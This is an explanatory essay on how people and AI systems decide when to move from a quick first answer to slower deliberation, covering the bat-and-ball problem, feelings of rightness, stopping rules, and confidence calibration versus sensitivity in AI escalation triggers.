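# How AI systems could know when to escalate from fast answers to deliberation

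## What does it mean to escalate from a fast answer to deliberation?

The bat-and-ball problem is an arithmetic question that psychologists use to study how people check their own thinking. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? For most people, "10 cents" comes to mind at once. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first question of a three-question test given to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third of them got every question wrong, and 17% got all three right.

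The arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem is easy, but people often don't notice that their first answer needs checking. Frederick observes that nearly everyone who does not answer "10 cents" gives the correct answer, "5 cents". People who missed the problem also had little idea that others might miss it. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%. With the square root of 19,163, no number comes to mind, so anyone who wants the answer has to work it out. The bat-and-ball problem does bring an answer to mind, so something has to determine whether to accept that answer or check it.

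The same choice now arises in many AI systems, and the same four terms apply to people and machines. A *fast answer* is one that a person or system produces without extended intermediate reasoning. *Deliberation* is slower work on the question before the final answer, and it takes more effort or computation. *Escalation* means passing a case from the fast answer to something slower, and a *trigger* is the signal that causes an escalation when it crosses a threshold. Here "10 cents" is the fast answer, working out the difference in price is deliberation, and a moment's doubt could be the trigger. Someone who writes down "10 cents" and moves on felt no doubt, or too little to cross the threshold.

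Deliberation does not necessarily make an answer more accurate. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews evidence that people who answer correctly after reflection have often already given the correct answer when forced to respond at once. De Neys also cites a large study in which limiting deliberation across a wide range of such tasks lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helps in some cases and is wasted in many others, so it matters which cases are escalated.

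### Dual-process theory and its critics

The usual account of these two ways of answering is dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into intuitive and reflective kinds, popularly called "System 1" and "System 2". Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which rapid, autonomous processes supply a default response and reflective reasoning may or may not then intervene. They define reflective reasoning by its heavy use of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and its support for hypothetical thinking, such as supposing that the ball costs 10 cents and seeing what follows. Slowness, awareness and correctness often accompany reflection, but they are not part of this definition. Stanovich introduced the "System 1" and "System 2" labels, but both psychologists have since dropped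 them because they falsely suggest two particular systems in the brain.

Critics think even this concedes too little. They object that speed, effort, awareness and control do not reliably go together, so sorting thoughts into two types misdescribes most of them. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* collects examples from the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh. A skilled typist types intentionally but pays no attention to individual keystrokes. "10 cents" comes to mind involuntarily, but only in a person who is trying to solve the problem. Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that dual-process theory needs only a single dichotomy, not a matching list of traits. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) answered that a theory whose one defining feature correlates with nothing else cannot predict anything. The critics seem right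 about the popular version of the theory, and "System 1" and "System 2" are best read as labels for ways of thinking, not for separate parts of the mind. Even a theory with one kind of thinking has to explain why people sometimes do more of it, so the practical question of when to deliberate remains.

### Monitoring and control

Any system that escalates needs a process that assesses its first answer and a process that acts on the assessment. Psychologists call these monitoring and control. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare the pair to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature in the background and can signal the furnace to start or stop. Similarly, people have a running sense of how certain they are, which starts, prolongs or ends mental effort. People who feel confident act on their answer. Those who feel unsure hesitate, gather information or try another approach,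 and those who feel unable to do the task may seek help or give up.

The thermostat comparison makes the mind's monitoring look more reliable than it is. A thermostat measures the quantity it regulates, but people can't directly measure whether an answer is right. They infer it from cues, as Ackerman and Thompson stress, and the inference is only as good as the cues. An answer that arrives quickly tends to bring a strong feeling of rightness, the sense that a first answer is correct, whether or not it is. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person can therefore feel sure enough of a wrong answer to accept it without deliberating.

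Control can fail even when monitoring works, because detecting a doubtful answer helps only if the system has a better way to handle it. *Position* (Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should have monitoring and control by design, points to a theoretical result about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier may detect its own errors accurately and still perform worse overall if it has no good way of choosing the replacement category.

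An AI system can escalate by letting the same model reason for longer, passing the case to a stronger model, or handing it to a person. Longer reasoning needs no second system, but it draws on the same model, so it is better suited to fixing a mistake in method than to supplying a missing fact. A stronger model may know more and usually costs more per question. A person can contribute information that no model has access to, such as what the user wanted, but people are slow and there are few of them relative to the number of outputs.

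These options can also substitute for one another. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the "effort" setting in the AI company's programming tool controls how long the model thinks, how much it verifies and how far it proceeds before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for context than to spend computation working something out. Lowering the setting may therefore leave more of the deliberation to the user.

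### Direct and reasoning modes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each new token depends on all the text before it. In direct mode the response begins straight after the question. In reasoning mode the model first generates a thinking trace, usually much longer than the response, and only then generates the response, with both the question and the trace as input. *HyperThink (2026)* sets the difference out formally. Write *q* for the question, *c* for the trace and *r* for the response:

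- Direct mode: draw *r* from p(*r* | *q*).
- Reasoning mode: draw *c* from p(*c* | *q*), then draw *r* from p(*r* | *q*, *c*).

A reasoning model uses its trace as scratch paper. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a single-pass answer as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". Reasoning models learn to do all three in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, teaches its models to try different strategies and recognize mistakes before they respond.

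A single model can both answer directly and deliberate, and engineers call such a model a hybrid-reasoning model. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization (2026)* describes a common arrangement in which the two modes share every parameter and differ only in the prompt template. For a direct answer, the template inserts an empty thinking block after the question, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking. *HRBench (2026)*, a benchmark for switching between modes, defines a mode as a budget of reasoning tokens. The budget may be an on-off choice or any number from zero to a maximum, so escalation can be a matter of degree.

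The boundary between fast answers and deliberation is no clearer in AI systems than in psychology. A direct response can still contain worked steps, as *HyperThink* notes. *Path-Lock Expert (2026)* compared released hybrid models with a model trained only to answer directly and found that the hybrid models' direct mode "behaves like a softened form of thinking". Telling a model to answer directly may not work. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a phrase discouraging thought did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

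Whether an answer counts as fast also depends on the alternative. A chatbot's direct answer is fast compared with deliberation but slow compared with the output of some specialized models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) classes all large language models as System 2, because they generate token by token and typically take between half a second and five seconds. It reserves "System 1" for specialized models that return a category or a score in 10 to 70 milliseconds.

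### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a model attaches a confidence to each answer, and the system escalates whenever that confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence can be good in two ways.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

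ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

*Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

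An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 70% | 65% |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 70% | 60% |
| ECE, one bin per stated value | 0 | 0.425 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger, because it gives every answer the same confidence. A threshold above 70% escalates all 1,000 questions, and any other threshold escalates none. If the budget allows 300 escalations, the system has to choose them at random. On average, it will catch 90 of the 300 errors and use the other 210 escalations on answers that were already right.

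Model B is badly calibrated. Its answers with 65% confidence are always right, a gap of 35 percentage points, and its answers with 60% confidence are always wrong, a gap of 60 points, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.425. Yet a threshold of 62% escalates all 300 errors and no correct answers.

The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all of model B's answers go into one wide bin, their average confidence is 63.5% and their accuracy is 70%, so the ECE drops to 0.065.

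Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with a sample of marked answers can relabel 65% as "certainly right" and 60% as "certainly wrong", which corrects the calibration without changing the ordering. Relabeling can't help model A, because its confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Calibration still matters when the threshold is a stated level of risk, such as "escalate if the chance of error exceeds 10%", because then the model's confidence has to match how often it is right. Chuprov and colleagues warn that evaluators who do not separate these properties will confuse different sources of failure.

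### A cheap decision, made early

Model B's trigger is perfect because the example makes it so, and free for the same reason. A real trigger takes computation. Chuprov and colleagues express the problem as a single quantity to minimize:

average (loss from errors + α × cost of the chosen mode) + β × overhead of the controller

The controller is whatever chooses the mode, and α and β set how much weight the designer gives each kind of resource use. Suppose a fast answer uses 1 unit, deliberation uses 20, and 30% of cases escalate. The average is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, plus whatever the trigger uses, compared with 20 for deliberating every time. A trigger that uses 13 units cancels the saving. Chuprov and colleagues argue that the controller can save more than it uses, but they leave open exactly when it does.

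The decision to deliberate also comes before the slow answer exists. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes its Claude models as weighing the complexity of each request and deciding whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, which means predicting the value of reasoning that hasn't been done yet. A system could avoid this prediction by always generating several full answers and keeping the best, but it would then do the slow work even when the fast answer was fine. Theories of human thinking face the same problem, since a mind cannot compare its hunch with a considered answer it has not yet worked out. For example, the surest way to find out that "10 cents" is wrong is to work out the price of the ball, which already takes deliberation. De Neys argues that the traditional accounts never explained how a fast process can trigger a slow one.

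## What makes people stop and think?

In her metacognitive reasoning theory, the psychologist Valerie Thompson proposes that a first answer comes with a *feeling of rightness*, and that people are more likely to reconsider the answer when this feeling is weak. Such a trigger would take very little effort beyond producing the answer itself.

### The two-response procedure

Most tests record only a final answer, which isn't enough to check this theory. Someone who writes "5 cents" for the price of the ball may have thought of it at once, or may have started with "10 cents" and corrected it. In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook told these cases apart with a *two-response procedure*:

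1. The participant reads a problem and quickly gives the first answer that comes to mind.
2. The participant rates how right that answer feels.
3. The problem appears again, with no time limit.
4. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The experimenters record the rating, the rethinking time and whether the answer changed.

The procedure depends on people giving their first answer without deliberation, but they can deliberate a little even in a hurry. According to Ackerman and Thompson, experimenters usually ask participants to confirm that they gave the first answer that came to mind, and often impose a deadline or a mental load, such as a second task that ties up working memory. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used both with trick questions such as "How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark?" People usually answer "two", although the ark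 was Noah's. Ackerman and Thompson also report good evidence that asking for a quick answer first doesn't distort the final one.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked people whether the conclusion of a short logical argument followed from its premises. Answers that came quickly felt more right. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, found the same pattern with "if–then" inferences and probability problems.

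*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) repeated the procedure in two experiments, each with 40 undergraduates and 48 arguments. One invalid argument was: if a plant is a weed, it is an oak tree; if it is an oak tree, it is a flower; so if it is a flower, it is a weed. Participants rated their feeling of rightness on a seven-point scale.

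| | Answer kept | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rightness, experiment 1 | 5.35 | 3.86 |
| Feeling of rightness, experiment 2 | 4.64 | 3.36 |
| Rethinking time, experiment 1 | 11.4 s | 20.1 s |
| Rethinking time, experiment 2 | 12.2 s | 18.8 s |

The weaker the feeling, the longer people tended to spend rethinking, with an average correlation of −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second. The correlation between the time to a first answer and the feeling was only −0.17 in both. Squaring that figure suggests that speed accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feeling, so it can only be one influence among several.

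This rethinking raised accuracy only slightly, from 59.7% to 61.9% in the first experiment and from 60.7% to 63.4% in the second, on yes-or-no questions where guessing gives 50%. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's table of sample problems labels a valid argument as invalid and an invalid one as valid, and the scoring may have used the same labels. Participants were also told to give their first answers quickly but had no deadline, and they took seven to nine seconds on average to start responding. Some of the useful deliberation may already have happened by then.

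### Where the feeling comes from

*Fluency*, the ease and speed with which an answer comes to mind, is a major cue behind the feeling of rightness. It is often a fair guide, because easy problems tend to produce quick, correct answers. But an answer can also come easily for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

Wason's selection task, a card puzzle, shows how this happens. In a standard version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to test is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 3, the cards the rule mentions.

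Thompson and two colleagues gave 104 people a modified version of the Wason selection task, showing one card at a time and asking for an initial answer and then a final one. When people chose cards that the rule mentioned, they answered faster, felt surer they were right, spent less time rethinking and changed their answers less often. Matching a card to the wording of the rule takes little effort, whether the choice is right or wrong. For the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", choosing the A is right and choosing the 3 is wrong.

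Other cues can mislead too. Ackerman and Thompson note that HIWEN is harder to unscramble than HNWEI (both make "whine"), yet people judge pronounceable anagrams like HIWEN to be easier. Familiar subject matter makes people more confident in their reasoning, even though their background knowledge can bias it. Some cues do help. Problems that bring two competing answers to mind are harder on average, and people feel less sure of their answers to them. How well confidence tracks accuracy therefore depends on the task, and people can't tell from the feeling alone whether to trust it on a given problem.

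Most of this evidence is correlational, so a hard problem could produce both a slow answer and a weak feeling without one causing the other. Richardson and Ball (2024), in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, argue that ease itself raises confidence, and an experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe supports this. Participants saw a problem, then a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when these appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300. The experimenters supplied the solutions, though, so the result may not fully apply to answers that people produce themselves.

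Stewart and colleagues tested whether the time taken to enter an answer also matters. They had reason to suspect it might, because memory research had found that people who write words with their nondominant hand expect to remember them less well, although they recall just as many. On half the trials, the researchers slowed the mouse so that entering the first answer took about three seconds longer. The average feeling of rightness was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one in the first experiment, and 4.48 and 4.57 in the second. Rethinking time hardly changed either. The feeling seems to depend on how easily an answer comes to mind, not on how long it takes to enter.

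Participants could see that the mouse was slow and may have discounted the delay, and an experiment with 40 people can miss a small effect. If the result holds, anyone who wants to make people doubt their first answers will probably have to intervene before those answers come to mind.

### Does hard-to-read text make people think?

Making text hard to read affects people at that earlier point, and for a time it seemed to work. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the three-question test that starts with the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read it in a normal font got 1.90 questions right on average, and those who read it in a hard-to-read font got 2.45. The researchers proposed that students thought harder because they mistook the difficulty of reading the problems for difficulty in the problems themselves.

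Thompson and colleagues found that the ease of producing an answer predicted people's feeling of rightness about it. In five experiments, the ease of reading the problem had no effect on this feeling, on later confidence or on accuracy. People spent longer on hard-to-read problems but did not change their answers. In two final experiments, hard-to-read text did improve scores on the bat-and-ball test, but only among people of high cognitive ability.

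*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) then pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 7,367 participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out an effect of practical size. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant improvement.

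The original improvement came entirely from one question, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard-to-read font solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the overall difference would not have been significant. On the bat-and-ball problem, the normal-font group did slightly better.

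Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the hard-to-read font helps only people of high ability, as Alter's and Thompson's groups had both suggested. It did not help Yale students or people with high scores on an intelligence test. It also did not help the 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they learned that the tempting answers were wrong. These people were clearly able to benefit from more thought, but before the hint they scored 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one.

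The hard-to-read font slowed people down, from a typical 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra three seconds only on reading, so extra time on a task is weak evidence of reflection. The failure is strong evidence against using fonts to make people think, but weaker evidence against Thompson's theory, because the font did not weaken the feeling of rightness. For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether weakening that feeling would make people think more, and the evidence for that link is still largely correlational.

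The claim about fonts has nevertheless spread to advice about AI. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes an *HBR* article recommending that AI transcription tools display words in a harder-to-read font so that users find more errors. Hard-to-read text had reportedly helped people notice the wrong name in the question about Moses and the ark, a task much like proofreading, but Meyer and colleagues report that this effect did not replicate either.

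### How people decide to stop

Someone who starts to reconsider also has to decide when to stop. People are less confident in their slower answers in many tasks, and they give up when they can't become confident enough. An older account, the discrepancy reduction model, doesn't fit either finding. It assumes that people set a target, such as 80% confidence, and work until they reach it. They should then be as confident in an answer that took a minute as in one that took five seconds, and they should go on thinking forever if they can't reach the target.

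The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model* keeps the idea of a target but lets it fall as time passes. It also adds a time limit. Write *c(t)* for a person's confidence in their best answer after *t* seconds, *k(t)* for the confidence they require at that point, and *T* for the most time they will spend. They stop at the first moment when

*c(t)* ≥ *k(t)*, or *t* = *T*.

For example, suppose the required confidence starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point per second, with a limit of 60 seconds. An answer that comes to mind with 85% confidence passes immediately. An answer that starts at 40% and gains a quarter of a point per second passes after 32 seconds, at 48%. With a fixed target of 80%, the same answer would take 160 seconds to pass. If confidence never rises above 10%, the attempt ends at the 60-second limit.

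*A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) tested the model with 44 students. They solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" ("apple"). The students rated their confidence three seconds into each puzzle and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Half of them could respond "don't know" instead. Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups by how long they took.

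Students' confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but they ended with the lowest confidence on the puzzles that took longest. Among students who could respond "don't know", initial confidence in the second-fastest group averaged 33%, and they kept working. In the slowest group, they submitted answers at the same average confidence. Students therefore accepted a level of confidence later that they had not accepted earlier. Ackerman and Thompson report final confidence as low as 20%, even when people could have said "I don't know".

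Fluency is a rival explanation, since an answer may feel wrong just because it took a long time to find. But confidence rose as people worked on a puzzle, and it would have fallen if time spent simply eroded it. Ackerman allows that fluency may still affect the final rating. *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items* (2017) reports three experiments on studying in which people did appear to set a time limit.

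The original model does not easily explain why people give up well before any time limit. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore adds a lower confidence threshold, below which people stop trying. In three experiments with 596 people, participants answered a question, rated their confidence, and chose whether to submit the answer or opt out. Average confidence in the answers they withheld was between 30% and 47%, depending on the experiment and group, and was about the same whether they opted out early or late.

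In the same experiments, people submitted slower answers at lower confidence when solving word analogies, as the model's falling criterion predicts, but not when answering general-knowledge questions. Psychologists have no settled explanation for the difference. People also don't seem to stop at the best time by default. When Ackerman offered a bonus for solving more than four analogies a minute, average time fell from 13.9 to 11.0 seconds. Accuracy was 66% with the bonus and 70% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

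People were less willing to ask for help than to admit ignorance. On the general-knowledge questions, those who could answer "I don't know" without penalty did so 41% of the time. Those who could instead ask for help, at half the value of a correct answer, did so only 17% of the time. The obvious explanation is the penalty for asking, though Ackerman suggests that people may also avoid asking to protect their self-image.

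Opting out can raise the accuracy of the answers people do submit. In the group that could say "I don't know", 49% of all answers were right, compared with 65% of submitted answers. This works only if people tend to doubt their wrong answers. In an earlier experiment by Ackerman with word puzzles, people opted out about 25% of the time and got 55% of their submitted answers right. On misleading problems like the bat and ball, they got only about 35% right but opted out just 7% of the time, because their wrong answers felt right.

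## Why do people keep a wrong first answer?

A person who writes "10 cents" for the price of the ball may never have doubted the answer, may have doubted it but written it anyway, or may have been unable to work out the right price even with unlimited time.

### Three kinds of failure

Stanovich proposed a model in 2018 that separates these cases. As Burič describes it in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (2023), to replace a tempting wrong answer, a person must know the relevant rule, notice that it conflicts with the first answer, and then override that answer. Stanovich calls knowledge of the rule "mindware". For the bat and ball, the mindware is enough arithmetic to see that the two prices must add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00. De Neys and Bonnefon had earlier drawn much the same division in *The whys and whens of individual differences in thinking biases*.

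The failures should leave different traces, and they call for different remedies:

| What goes wrong | Response time | Confidence | Final answer | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices nothing | Short | High | The tempting one | A warning or other trigger |
| The person notices but does not override | Longer | Lower | The tempting one | More time, fewer distractions, pen and paper |
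| The person lacks the knowledge | Short if nothing seems wrong, long if they try to work it out | High or low, for the same reason | The tempting one or another wrong one | Teaching, or someone who knows |

Missing knowledge is hard to tell from inattention. In Stanovich's model, people who don't know the rule can't detect a conflict, because they know of nothing that contradicts their first answer. They may therefore answer as quickly and confidently as someone who knows the rule but wasn't paying attention. People who have practiced the rule thoroughly apply it automatically, so the right answer comes to mind first and they don't have to override anything.

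*Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) used response times to test a simpler explanation, that people who fail these problems are "cognitive misers" who don't want to make the effort. If so, tempting wrong answers should be quick and right answers slow. The researchers timed 391 undergraduates on Frederick's three questions. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people are asked how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, but many people say 24. The table shows the median time for each kind of answer and how many people gave it.

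| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35 s (117) | 19 s (259) | 27 s (15) |
| Machines and widgets | 29 s (119) | 24 s (209) | 34 s (63) |
| Lily pads | 28 s (163) | 25 s (179) | 51 s (49) |

Right answers were significantly slower than tempting wrong ones only on the bat-and-ball problem. Across all three questions, the correlation between time and accuracy was just 0.18. The slowest answers were the unusual wrong ones to the lily-pad question, which did not come from cognitive misers. The people who gave them seem to have worked hard with a method that could not succeed.

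Stanovich's categories are useful for sorting errors, but his account of how the parts interact has done less well in tests. Burič measured how automatic the relevant knowledge was in 196 people. Those with more automatic knowledge should have been better at detecting conflicts, but this was true on only one of the measures. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, tested the prediction that if able people fail mainly because they don't notice the trap, a warning should help people with a large working memory the most. Neither of their two studies found this effect. People with a larger working memory simply did better, which suggests that ability matters as well as willingness to think.

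### Telling people that the answer is wrong

Pointing out an error is one way to separate people who haven't noticed it from people who can't fix it. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick did this in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which covers 59 studies with 72,310 people, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem.

Five studies tested warnings on 3,219 people, who saw either the plain bat-and-ball problem or one of four warnings with it. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, 13% of people solved the plain problem and 23% solved it with the simplest warning, "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". Other comparisons ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

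A warning leaves people to find the error themselves, so Meyer and Frederick next tried a more specific hint, "10 cents is not the answer", in eight experiments with 7,766 people. Five experiments compared people who saw the hint from the start with people who never saw it, and the hint raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points. In the other three, everyone answered first, then saw the hint and could revise, and the success rate rose by 16 to 22 points. Even with the hint, many people still failed, and in some experiments most did.

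The experiments with a late hint divide people into three groups, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*. The "reflective" solve the problem on the first try. The "careless" answer 10 and change it to 5 when they learn that 10 is wrong. The "hopeless" are unable or unwilling to find the right answer even after the hint. The careless fit the case of a person who didn't notice the error, since they knew enough to correct it once they were told. The hopeless group is mixed, because "unable or unwilling" covers people who lack the knowledge, fail to override their first answer or aren't interested. Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, puts nearly half of online participants in this group.

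Some of these people were probably not reading the question. In a version with prices of $110 and $100, Meyer and Frederick asked 2,002 people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and only 31% gave that answer. They told another 1,001 people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5, and only 77% did. That task required no arithmetic, so a lack of arithmetic skill can't explain why the other 23% failed. Marginal Revolution says that participants weren't paid for correct answers and that some may have been joking, but that this probably doesn't explain the results. Still, the size of the hopeless group in an online survey that doesn't pay for correct answers is a poor estimate of how many people are unable to solve the problem.

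### Tempting wrong answers and overconfidence

People who keep a wrong first answer because they can't be bothered to check it should have at least some doubt about it. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, measured how much doubt people have and whether a tempting wrong answer reduces it. Participants in four studies rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 9.

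The first two studies compared Frederick's three questions with general-knowledge questions, which rarely bring a particular wrong answer to mind. The two kinds of question were about equally hard. In the first study, for example, students got 62% of Frederick's questions right and 66% of the general-knowledge ones. The third study replaced the general-knowledge questions with arithmetic problems that have no tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when it and a cake cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. The fourth used 20 problems of several types. Half had a tempting wrong answer, and Mata had altered the other half so that the tempting answer was right.

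| Average confidence (1–9) | Wrong, trick problem | Wrong, comparison problem | Right, trick problem | Right, comparison problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (59 people) | 6.82 | 4.35 | 8.49 | 7.11 |
| Study 2 (90 people) | 6.56 | 4.09 | 7.99 | 6.72 |
| Study 3 (101 people) | 6.27 | 5.37 | 8.05 | 7.33 |
| Study 4 (139 people) | 6.27 | 4.17 | 6.86 | 7.05 |

In every study, people were more confident in their wrong answers to trick problems than in their other wrong answers. In the first two studies, they were about as confident in their wrong answers to trick problems as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Any confidence threshold that escalated most of the trick-problem errors would therefore have escalated many correct general-knowledge answers. Students also overestimated their scores on the trick problems and underestimated their scores on general knowledge. In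 the first study, they thought they had solved 2.41 of Frederick's three questions but had solved 1.86, and they guessed they had scored 5.92 out of 10 on general knowledge but had scored 6.64.

People had some awareness of their errors, since they still rated right answers to trick problems higher than wrong ones. But the difference was smaller than on the comparison problems. In the fourth study, it was 0.59 points for trick problems and 2.88 for comparison problems. In the terms used for AI systems, the tempting answer reduced sensitivity as well as calibration.

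The third and fourth studies are weaker evidence than the first two. In the third, only 35 people made both kinds of error, and the difference in their confidence between the two kinds narrowly missed statistical significance. The cake problem also differs from the bat-and-ball problem in more than the missing trap, because it states one of the prices and needs only a subtraction. In the fourth, getting a comparison problem wrong meant missing an answer that was both tempting and right. Many of those errors may have been guesses, which people would rate low in confidence.

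Mata also estimated how strongly the tempting answers attracted each person in the fourth study. The method assumes that people either control their response or, failing that, may go along with the tempting answer:

- Control: C = (share right when the tempting answer is right) − (share wrong when it is wrong)
- Pull of the tempting answer: A = (share wrong when it is wrong) / (1 − C)

On average, people got 84% of the comparison problems right and 68% of the trick problems wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives C = 0.16 and A = 0.68 / 0.84 = 0.81. As Mata predicted, the confidence of people with a higher A tended to differ less between right and wrong answers to trick problems, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

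Mata argues that people who give the tempting answer are mostly unaware that there is another. In earlier experiments that Mata cites, people became much less confident in their wrong answers after seeing the correct one as a possibility, and somewhat less confident after thinking of answers that others might give. But doubt doesn't guarantee a correction, since only 31% of people who had been asked to consider $5 got the answer right.

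### When deliberation defends the first answer

People who do stop to check their first answer may end up defending it. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes an experiment in which Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group worked out the prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them also arrived at $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices said yes, but three-quarters of those who had come up with the same prices themselves argued that the difference was $100.

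Weaker arithmetic can't explain much of the difference, though the people in the second comparison had all fallen for the trap and may have been worse at arithmetic to begin with. Most people fall for the trap, so if hardly anyone in a whole group gets the subtraction wrong, few of those who fall for it would get it wrong either. Producing the wrong answer seems to have changed how people did a sum they could otherwise do easily. People in this state keep their answer even though they have the knowledge to correct it and have looked directly at the contradiction.

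Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check their answers only roughly, which can catch large errors but miss small ones. Most people seem to reach "10 cents" by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. The resulting prices have the right total, and their difference is 90 cents, which is close to the required $1.00. If the bat instead costs 60 cents more than the ball, the same subtraction gives 50 cents for the ball and 60 cents for the bat. Their difference is then only 10 cents, which is obviously wrong. When Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference in the problem, people slowed down and their success rate rose from 14% to 57%.

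People can also waste deliberation without defending a first answer. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, review experiments in which people misapplied a rule they had learned. Suppose a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and a randomly chosen member sounds like an engineer. The member is still more likely to be a lawyer, because lawyers far outnumber engineers. If the researchers first picked two lawyers and two engineers and then chose from those four, the original numbers no longer matter, but many people still used them. *Thinking false and slow* (2023) found, among 664 people, that believers in claims such as conspiracy theories took significantly longer over Frederick's test than non-believers but scored worse.

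Even so, deliberation usually does more than defend the first answer. Meyer reports that time pressure, which limits deliberation, greatly reduces success on the bat-and-ball problem. In his experience, encouraging people to take extra time has little effect. However, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) conclude in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* that an imposed delay does increase deliberation.

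Recordings of people thinking aloud also suggest that most tempting wrong answers come from too little reflection. Ball and Richardson describe two such studies with verbal trick questions. One question asks what you would light first if you had a single match and walked into a dark room with an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. (The answer is the match.) Most people who answered correctly had reflected, and most who gave the tempting answer had not. But in an earlier think-aloud study using Frederick's test, most people who answered correctly had started with the right answer, and many others kept the wrong one after reflecting. How much reflection helps may depend on how easy the right answer is to recognize once someone looks for it. "The match" is obvious in hindsight, but people still have to work out an answer like "5 cents" on Frederick's test.

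### What a trigger can fix

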